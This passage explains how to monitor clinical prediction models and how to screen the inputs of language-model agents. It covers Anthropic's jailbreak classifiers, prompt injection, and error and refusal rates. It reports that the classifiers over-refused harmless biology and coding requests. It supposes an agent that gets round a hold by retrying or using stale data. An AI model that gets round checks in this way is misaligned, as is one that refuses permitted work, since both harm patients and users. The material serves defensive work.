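The chart also couldn't have shown whether the extra alerts were wrong, and Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that, at the chosen threshold, a sepsis model had a detection rate of 62%, a false alarm rate of 12.4% and a PPV of 14.5%, in a hospital population where 3.3% of stays involved sepsis. Those rates imply alerts in about 14% of stays, most of which didn't involve sepsis.

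Two different changes would raise that share to about 20%. If sepsis became more common, affecting 15% of stays, and the model's detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, its PPV would rise to 47%. If sepsis stayed at 3.3% but a new illness raised the false alarm rate to 18.5%, the PPV would fall to 10%. A chart of alerts would look the same in both cases, although the hospital would need more staff in the first and a different threshold in the second.

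### Charts for inputs, outcomes and errors

A hospital has to track more than alerts to tell such cases apart. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) propose that hospitals set up units to monitor AI models with the control charts they already use in other quality work. Their example is an invented model that forecasts a patient's average blood pressure from the current pressure and heart rate, and warns staff if it predicts a fall below 65 mmHg within 15 minutes.

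The unit would keep three kinds of chart for this model. Charts of the inputs would track heart rate and current blood pressure, which staff can do without knowing what happened to the patient later. A chart of the outcome would track how common low blood pressure is. A chart of the errors would track the difference between each forecast and the pressure that staff later measured. If the hospital adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, patients with the same inputs may have different outcomes than before. The errors would then change even if the inputs didn't.

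Feng and colleagues simulated this with CUSUM charts. At the 30th patient, they changed the average blood pressure slightly and the relationship between the inputs and the outcome more strongly. An alarm came five patients later. This was a single simulated run with a sudden, large change, so it demonstrates the method but doesn't show how quickly it would detect a change on a ward.

The hospital announces some changes in advance, so staff don't need a chart to detect them. Feng and colleagues suggest that the unit's staff join the mailing lists that announce these changes. For other changes, they recommend a cause-and-effect diagram, which lists the possible causes of a drop in the model's accuracy by type, so that staff can work through them after an alarm.

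### Late outcomes and treated patients

Errors are the most direct evidence of a failing model, but a hospital can't calculate them until it knows the outcomes. A chart for a model that predicts 30-day survival is always at least 30 days behind. Feng and colleagues suggest also measuring how well the model predicts five-day survival, which would give a warning 25 days sooner. But fewer patients die within five days than within 30, so the five-day chart may need data from more patients to distinguish a real change from chance.

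A harder problem is that staff act on the model's predictions. Suppose the blood pressure model raises alerts for 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop low blood pressure without treatment, and misses another 20 who do develop it. Its PPV is 60% and its detection rate is 75%. If staff treat everyone with an alert and prevent 40 of the 60 episodes, the hospital's records will contain 20 correct alerts, 80 apparent false alarms and 20 missed cases. The PPV will seem to be 20% and the detection rate 50%, although the model has worked as intended. Feng and colleagues point out that a more effective model will appear to get worse faster.

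The cleanest solution is to withhold the predictions for a random sample of patients and measure the model's accuracy on them, but that may be unethical if the predictions help. Statisticians can instead try to estimate what would have happened without treatment, but those estimates depend on strong assumptions that would have to hold throughout monitoring. Feng and colleagues conclude that nobody has a definitive answer. A new model trained on the distorted records could also learn that patients who trigger alerts are usually safe. This problem is related to the feedback loop in Mayo's kidney stone system.

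In some cases the outcome never becomes known. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, applied control charts to a model that predicts whether a blood culture will find bacteria. The model is meant to reduce unnecessary cultures in emergency departments. If doctors skip the culture whenever the model predicts a negative result, the hospital will find out about the false positives but not the infections the model missed.

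### Two years of monitoring at the Mayo Clinic

*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes Control Tower, a Mayo Clinic model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. The model uses 126 inputs and makes about 80,000 predictions a day. The clinic's team had planned to collect data on which patients went on to receive palliative care, but other projects took priority. Without any outcome data, the team monitored the inputs and the predicted probabilities instead.

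Four members of the team took turns, a month at a time, checking the monitoring software every Monday and Thursday. The software compared data from the past two weeks with the training data. It listed each input's average, spread and share of missing values, and ranked the inputs by how much the model depended on them, so staff could investigate the important ones first. It also counted the day's predictions, because a count of zero means something has broken. A check usually took five to ten minutes.

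Most of the faults they logged were technical, such as a database that was slow to update overnight or an expired certificate. In one case, the team noticed that tests for troponin, a heart marker, seemed to be gradually disappearing. The hospital had adopted a new laboratory code for the test that was not in the training data, so the model was losing one of its inputs even though the blood tests were sound and the patients hadn't changed. The team fixed this by linking the new code to the old input and did not need to retrain the model.

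The team also agreed in advance what to tell doctors and nurses. A blue message meant normal operation, and a green one meant a minor change in layout. Yellow meant that staff should use their own judgement, for example because the scores were a day old. Red meant that they should not use the model, for example because an input was completely missing. Laboratories do something similar when they hold every result for one test after a failed control.

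Testing 126 inputs can produce many false alarms, as running many autoverification rules can. The software coloured an input's history red if it differed from the training data at a significance level of 5%. If the inputs were independent and nothing had changed, about six would be red on average, and the chance of having none would be 0.2%. With so much data, even trivial differences can be statistically significant. Ranking the inputs by importance and looking at the size of a change both help.

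Faust and colleagues report that the average predicted probability rose by 0.005% a day, which they call functionally small. If they mean percentage points, that adds up to about 3.7 points over two years, which could matter for a model that gives most patients a probability close to zero. Without outcome data, they couldn't tell whether the patients had become sicker or the model less accurate.

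### When changed inputs mean worse predictions

Whether a change in the inputs makes a model less accurate depends on which patients become more common:

overall error rate = Σ (share of each group × error rate in that group)

Suppose a model is wrong for 5% of patients under 75 and 15% of older patients, who make up a fifth of the total. Its overall error rate is 7%. If older patients become half of the total, the error rate rises to 10%, and a chart of patients' ages would have given a useful warning. Now suppose instead that the age mix stays the same but the share of men rises from 50% to 70%, and that the model is equally accurate for men and women of the same age. A chart of patients' sex would raise an alarm, but the error rate would still be 7%.

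A change in the inputs predicts worse performance if it increases the share of patients in groups for which the model is less accurate. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes a proposal by Rotalinti and colleagues to identify in advance the kinds of patient on whom a model makes the most errors, then monitor what share of new patients are of those kinds. This needs no new outcome data, but it assumes that the error rate within each group stays the same, so it can't detect when a new disease or treatment makes the model wrong about patients whose inputs resemble earlier ones.

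A model can also be less accurate in use than in testing because its developers tested it on unrepresentative groups. *AI-powered skin spectral imaging enables instant sepsis diagnosis and outcome prediction* reports on a model that recognises sepsis from images of the skin. Its AUROC was 0.91 when the people without sepsis were healthy volunteers or patients having pancreatic surgery. On new data from intensive care, it was 0.73. The researchers suspect that the model had partly learned differences in age, treatment and equipment between the original groups. An input check would have been correct to flag the intensive care patients as unfamiliar.

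Laboratory instruments can also bias a model's inputs, even when they meet the laboratory's standards. Yesil, Talli and colleagues, in *Impact of analytical bias on machine learning models for sepsis prediction*, tested the effect on a model that uses blood counts and the erythrocyte sedimentation rate, a marker of inflammation. They altered the results by amounts that laboratories consider acceptable, up to 7.7% for white cells, 6.7% for platelets and 31.6% for the sedimentation rate. Across 26 combinations of these biases, the AUROC fell from 90.6% to 87.8% at worst, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

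That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that acceptable bias is harmless. The study had only 211 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for the original AUROC ran from 80.6% to 98.7%. About half of the patients were outpatients, who are probably easier to distinguish from people with sepsis than other inpatients are.

The AUROC is also a poor measure of this kind of damage, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. If a bias raises every patient's risk score by 0.3 standard deviations, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. But if the hospital keeps its alert threshold, and the scores of patients without sepsis follow a bell curve, a false alarm rate of 12.4% rises to 19.6%. A test like Yesil's should also report the detection and false alarm rates at the hospital's threshold.

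### Charts of a model's score vectors

When outcomes are available, a hospital can use them to detect changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, as well as to count errors. *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (Wu and Apley, 2026) builds on a method that monitors a model's score vectors. A score vector lists how strongly, and in which direction, a case would push each of the model's parameters if developers retrained the model on it. These pushes average zero across the training data. If the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, the pushes from new cases begin to point in a consistent direction.

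For a model that fits a straight line, with input x, outcome y and prediction ŷ, the score vector is essentially

s = (y − ŷ, (y − ŷ) × x)

The first number in the score vector is the push on the line's height, and the second is the push on its slope. In Wu and Apley's first example, outcomes follow the line 16x + 5, with random variation of standard deviation 4. From the 201st new case on, half of the outcomes follow 12x + 3, so the average line becomes 14x + 4. The average error moves by only 1, a quarter of a standard deviation. The second number moves by 2, about half of its standard deviation, so it gives much stronger evidence of the change.

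The chart tracks the squared Mahalanobis distance between an EWMA of the score vectors and their average in the training data. In the example, this distance passed its control limit at case 258, after 58 changed cases.

That limit is hard to set. The earlier method fitted the model to half of the training data and used the other half to find the limit. With 2,000 cases and a target false alarm rate of 0.1%, this leaves 1,000 values for estimating a limit that only one value in 1,000 should fall outside. In Wu and Apley's simulations, the actual false alarm rate was above 6%.

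The procedure sets the chart's limit using a bootstrap, which imitates new data by resampling existing data. It draws 2,000 cases at random from the training set, allowing repeats, and fits a new copy of the model to them. It then calculates score vectors for the cases missing from that draw, about 37% of the original set, draws 200 simulated streams of future cases from them, and runs the chart on each stream. Repeating this with 100 copies of the model gives 20,000 streams. Because each copy has so few left-out cases, the variance of the moving averages is too high, by about 25% in this example, so the procedure scales the averages down. It then sets the limit at each point so that 0.1% of the streams exceed it. The false alarm rate stayed close to 0.1%.

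The method can use all of the training data to fit the model, which helps hospitals with few patients. But Mayo couldn't have used it for Control Tower, because the method needs outcomes and doesn't work directly with models built from decision trees. It also doesn't correct for the effect of treatment. If staff prevent the episodes that a model predicts, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, and the chart will eventually raise an alarm even though the model is working as intended.

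### Who should run the checks

Several laboratory professionals argue that AI models should come under the kind of quality system laboratories already have. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad recommend that developers retest a model after adding realistic bias, random error or missing values to its inputs, as Yesil and colleagues did. They want validation to account for new reagent batches, recalibration and replacement instruments. For language models, they would record the exact version in use, reassess it after each substantial update, and keep such updates separate from changes in the laboratory, because the two may need different responses.

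The troponin fault supports their case. A laboratory knows the day it adopts a new code or instrument, while the Mayo team had to work out the date from a gradual decline in the data. A laboratory also routinely checks a new method against its own patients before relying on it, whatever the manufacturer has reported. This matters for AI because the same model can perform differently in different places. Michigan Medicine describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters that examined why the Epic Sepsis Model's accuracy varied across nine hospitals.

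On the other hand, laboratories can't observe much of what can go wrong. Clinical models also use vital signs, diagnoses and hospital events, and most of the faults in Mayo's log came from databases and servers. Laboratories don't usually follow patients long enough to learn whether a prediction was right. Feng and colleagues think that no single clinical department has all the necessary skills, so they would assign monitoring to a hospital-wide unit. They expect this unit to share the work with the model's vendor, which can pool data from many hospitals but has a conflict of interest when it monitors its own product.

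A sensible division of responsibility would have the laboratory warn that unit about every change to its tests and work out how much bias each model can tolerate. The unit would monitor everything else and decide when to pause a model.

There is little evidence about which arrangement or method works best. Andersen and colleagues found 39 publications that described specific ways to monitor clinical AI, all from 2019 or later. A third were reviews or opinion papers, and another third were simulations. Only nine reported testing or using a method in clinical practice. The most popular measures, such as the detection rate and PPV, depend on outcome data that hospitals often lack. Measures based on inputs don't need outcome data, but Andersen and colleagues describe the relation between these measures and actual performance as highly unpredictable.

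The situation is similar outside medicine. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 publications and web sources that presented a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported one under offline or controlled conditions, and nine reported one in a live system.

### What the law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, both the company that supplies a high-risk AI system and the organisation that uses it must monitor it. Article 72 requires suppliers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Article 26 requires users, such as hospitals, to monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions. If they have reason to think it endangers people's health, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Users who control the input data must also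 ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring an input check. AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment count as high-risk, but these duties do not yet apply to them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies more heavily on reports of harm. Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices, and manufacturers must also report certain malfunctions. These rules work better for a pump that fails than for a model whose PPV slips from 15% to 10%, because the slip may never cause an event that anyone recognises as reportable. Federal law's definition of a medical device also excludes some software that supports doctors' decisions.

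When Feng and colleagues wrote in early 2022, the FDA required approved algorithms to stay unchanged, so a manufacturer couldn't simply retrain one whose accuracy had fallen. Later that year, Congress allowed manufacturers to get a plan for future changes authorised in advance. Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's reporting rules set a control limit or a maximum false alarm rate for monitoring. Andersen and colleagues found that public agencies stress monitoring but offer little or no guidance on which methods to use, so each hospital has to decide.

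## Screening the inputs of language models and AI agents

A clinical prediction model receives the same fields for every patient and produces a number that staff can ignore. An AI agent is a language model that can use other software, called tools, to search records, run programs or place orders. Much of its input is free text, and errors in the input can lead directly to wrong actions.

### What can be wrong with an agent's input

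Many of the faults also occur in laboratories. A value can be missing, or too old to describe the patient's current condition. A search for a common surname can return another person's record, which has the same effect as a mislabelled tube. A software update can change the format of a tool's output, so that 03/04 means 4 March instead of 3 April. Naveed and colleagues list the properties that engineers monitor to catch such faults, including whether data are complete, recent, consistent and structured as expected. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, an earlier review by the same group (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), traces bad data to bugs in the pipeline and to missing limits on what the system may accept.

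Agents are also exposed to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page, email or document to redirect the agent. A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence in a document as if the user had written it. Laboratories don't face this fault, because a contaminated blood sample gives a wrong result but can't change what the instrument does next.

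An agent uses the output of each step in the next, so its mistakes can also become its inputs. Naveed and colleagues warn that monitoring only the final response can miss invalid requests to tools, half-finished tasks, or unsafe actions that led to a correct answer. Developers therefore need to check both the user's first request and what each tool returns.

### From format checks to probes

The simplest screen is format and range validation. Ordinary software rejects a tool's output if a required field is empty, a number is outside its limits or a date is in the future. These checks require almost no computation, but they work only for data with a fixed structure.

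A text-likelihood filter can screen free text. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), given the tokens before it. The filter summarises the probabilities of all T tokens as the perplexity:

perplexity = exp[−(1/T) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)]

If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A corrupted file might have a perplexity in the thousands, and the filter holds anything above a set limit. Like the OOD scores for images, perplexity measures only how unusual an input is, so the filter may hold a correct list of laboratory codes and will pass a well-written letter about the wrong patient.

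A trained classifier instead learns from examples of harmful and harmless text. Real attacks are too rare to supply enough examples, so developers generate artificial ones, much as researchers simulate swapped sample tubes.

Developers can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. While a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

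p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The probe adds little computation because the model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. The probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096), while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

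### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The AI company Anthropic has published error rates and costs for the screens that protect its Claude models. The screens were originally meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They mainly target jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which used one classifier for users' inputs and another for the model's outputs. Anthropic trained both on synthetic text generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed. When a new threat appears, developers can change the rules and generate new training data. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing costs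 by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

The 2026 successor has two stages. A probe scores every exchange between user and model, token by token. It smooths the scores with an exponentially weighted average, the same calculation as in a laboratory's EWMA chart, so a single odd word can't trigger it.

Each training label applied to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange can begin harmlessly. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings. The team instead weighted each token's error by the exponential of its smoothed score, so a token scoring +4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one scoring −4. This gives the harmless opening of a harmful exchange little influence, while a high score in a harmless exchange incurs a large penalty.

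If the smoothed score passes a threshold, the system doesn't refuse yet. It sends the exchange to a larger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together, and then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe and the larger classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. However, the classifier can't catch anything the probe fails to pass on.

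The average computing cost of such a system is

cost = cost of first stage + share passed on × cost of second stage

In an earlier two-stage version, a small language model screened every exchange using a third of the larger classifier's compute, and passed about 10% on to that classifier. The total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5%, so the total falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier version's. This agrees with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

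The table compares four versions. In it, a serious weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
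| One classifier for request and answer | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

It is much clearer that the newer system costs less than that it is more robust. If the first and last systems were equally robust and testers found weaknesses at random, the split of weaknesses between them would favour the newer system at least this much about 15% of the time. The testers' rewards and questions also changed between systems. Determined attackers have got past such screens, including the two-stage version without a probe.

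Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate by running the new system in the background on real traffic for a month. It calls this an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The drop is only about a third when compared with the updated separate classifiers in the table, and the two intermediate versions refused fewer requests than the final one.

The false alarm rate also depended on the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the earlier versions of the classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, those versions refused between 0.036% and 0.073%.

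### When hostile requests are rare

Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is hostile, and a screen detects 95% of hostile requests with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Then

PPV = (0.95 × 0.00001) / (0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.005 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.2%

Out of 10 million requests, the screen catches 95 of the 100 hostile ones and flags about 50,000 harmless ones. Even if the false alarm rate fell to 0.05%, only about 2% of flags would be correct. People can't review that many flags at the speed of a conversation, so the second stage is another classifier.

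False alarms are more disruptive for an agent because the chance of at least one grows with each step, as it does with each added autoverification rule. If each step has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, a task with 100 independent steps has about a 5% chance of at least one.

The false alarms are also spread unevenly across users. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the comparison classifiers did. A biologist may therefore face a much higher false alarm rate than average.

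### A deliberately wide margin

Anthropic accepted many more false alarms when it released a more capable model in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers that screen for requests involving cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic reported that this "fallback" happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests and the new classifiers cover more subjects.

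The rate was far higher in the subjects that the classifiers cover. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic and a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The classifier also blocked everyday requests, such as help with interpreting laboratory results. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules, retrained the classifier and reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. If the new classifier detects as many harmful requests as the old one, its positive predictive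 value (PPV) is nearly seven times as high. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful content, but gives no detection rate.

In cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic first made its screening stricter. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned to service after a suspension in June, it had a new classifier that blocked one reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, and attackers can change their methods, as people who cheat on urine tests do.

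Anthropic's September system card for Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, describes another wide margin for cybersecurity, but with fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. The current model, Fable 5.2, still has cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic invites organisations doing beneficial work in those fields to apply for access to Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model without the safeguards that make Fable suitable for all users (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Vetting should lower the base rate of hostile requests, so a screen whose false alarms are acceptable for the public may not be justified for vetted users.

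### An agent that drafts prescriptions

Classifiers for hostile requests can't detect a laboratory result that belongs to the wrong patient. The following example shows how laboratory checks could help. The patient, the dosing rule and most of the limits are invented.

An agent drafts prescriptions for an antibiotic that the kidneys remove from the blood, and a doctor signs them. The agent estimates how quickly the kidneys clear the drug, using a standard formula for women:

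clearance (mL/min) = 1.04 × (140 − age) × weight in kg / creatinine in µmol/L

The patient is 70 years old, 160 cm tall and weighs 60 kg. Her creatinine has been steady at 150 for a year, so her clearance is 1.04 × 70 × 60 / 150 = 29. The agent's instructions are to halve the dose if clearance is below 30.

Before the agent can use the data, separate software applies six checks:

- Format: every required field contains a value of the right type.
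- Age of result: the laboratory measured creatinine within the past seven days.
- Identity: the hospital number and date of birth on the result match those on the prescription.
- Range: creatinine is between 20 and 1,500.
- Change: creatinine has changed by −25% to +40% since the previous result.
- Consistency: weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres is between 12 and 50.

| Fault | Value the agent would use | Clearance | Dose | Checks that hold it |
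|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Creatinine 150 | 29 | Half | None |
| Missing result | No creatinine | – | – | Format |
| Result from three years ago | Creatinine 75 | 58 | Full | Age of result |
| Another patient's record | Creatinine 75 | 58 | Full | Identity, change |
| Another patient's blood under her label | Creatinine 75 | 58 | Full | Change |
| Creatinine sent in mg/dL | Creatinine 1.7 | 2,569 | Full | Range, change |
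| Weight sent in pounds | Weight 132 | 64 | Full | Consistency |
| Another patient's blood under her label | Creatinine 140 | 31 | Full | None |

The range check holds only one of these faults, because most of the wrong values are possible. A weight of 132 kg is possible but not very plausible for someone 160 cm tall. The last fault changes creatinine by only 7% and passes every check, yet the patient would get twice the correct dose because her clearance is so close to the cut-off.

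The identity check probably gives the most benefit for the work it creates. It needs no statistical limit, so it should rarely raise a false alarm. It can also catch the agent fetching the wrong record, which the laboratory can't catch because it happens after the result is released. The change check creates more work, because it uses Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro's limits, which flag about 10% of inpatients' results. The laboratory may already have investigated the change. If so, the result should reach the agent with a note of what staff found, so that the doctor doesn't have to investigate it again.

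None of the six checks would hold a referral letter containing a planted instruction to ignore kidney function, though a trained classifier might. The hospital can also limit the damage by having ordinary software calculate the dose from the laboratory and pharmacy fields, so that nothing in a letter can alter it. The checks are also better run outside the agent, because text that misled the agent could affect them if the agent ran them itself.

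There is little published evidence about how well such checks work on agents. Naveed and colleagues found that evaluation was particularly lacking for generative AI, where most of the evidence comes from vendors' claims and other informal sources. Developers do test whether models follow planted instructions. Anthropic's June 2026 system card reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan. Another Anthropic system card reports that Sonnet 5 resists planted instructions better than its predecessor but refuses more harmless requests in tests of cybersecurity-related coding. These tests measure how the models behave, not how often checks detect stale results or misfiled records. A hospital could measure that detection rate by inserting known faults into old records, as researchers do for delta checks.

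### When holding an input does harm

Holding a flagged input is worthwhile if

PPV × harm of acting on a faulty input > harm of the delay

With a PPV of 0.2%, holding a flagged input is worthwhile only if acting on a faulty one would do more than 500 times as much harm as the delay. Helping someone build a biological weapon easily meets that condition. For prescriptions, it depends on the patient. If 5% of the prescribing agent's flags are correct, a hold is worthwhile when a wrong dose would do more than 20 times as much harm as waiting. That may well be true of a routine prescription that can wait until the afternoon. But a patient with sepsis needs antibiotics quickly, and a hold that nobody reads for three hours could do more harm than the wrong dose.

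To reduce the harm of delay without loosening the checks, the hospital can give every hold a time limit. When the limit expires, the software calls a doctor who can prescribe without the agent.

Anthropic's fallback to a weaker model also reduces the harm of a false alarm, because the user still gets an answer. It suits hostile requests, since the weaker model gives an attacker less help, but not faulty data, since that model would calculate the same clearance of 58 from the same wrong creatinine.

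Retrying can make a hold ineffective. If a faulty input had an independent 5% chance of passing on each attempt, the chance that it would pass at least once in ten attempts would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Laboratories have the same problem when staff remeasure a control until it passes. A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same data, but an agent can submit different data. After a hold on the latest creatinine, it might find an old value in a clinic letter and use that instead. An agent with no hostile purpose might do this because it was told to finish the prescription. The software should therefore hold the whole task, so that no prescription for this patient can go ahead until a person has cleared it.

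The agent's software must also be able to recognise a hold. Anthropic at first limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without telling users. In a later apology, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog, the company explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. It concluded that hiding them had been "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests of this kind now fall back visibly, and Willison quotes an announcement that Anthropic's programming interface will return a reason for each refusal. This matters even more for agents than for people in a conversation, because software that receives a reason can retry after a network error but stop after a hold. If the limit were hidden, the agent would build its next steps on a deliberately weakened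 answer without anyone knowing.

Retries can also fail for technical reasons. According to an industry article by Hyrax (2026), retry buttons and the steps that follow a tool's output often create a new request, which can lose the setting that allows a fallback. The article also cites a user's report that the names of connected tools can trigger a flag, regardless of what the user wanted. An agent with such a tool would be held again on every retry, even though its data were fine.

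A hold partway through a task can also cause harm. If the prescribing agent cancels the patient's old antibiotic and a check then holds the order for the new one, she is left with no antibiotic. Developers can avoid this by running every check before the first step that is hard to undo, or by making the cancellation take effect only when the new prescription does.
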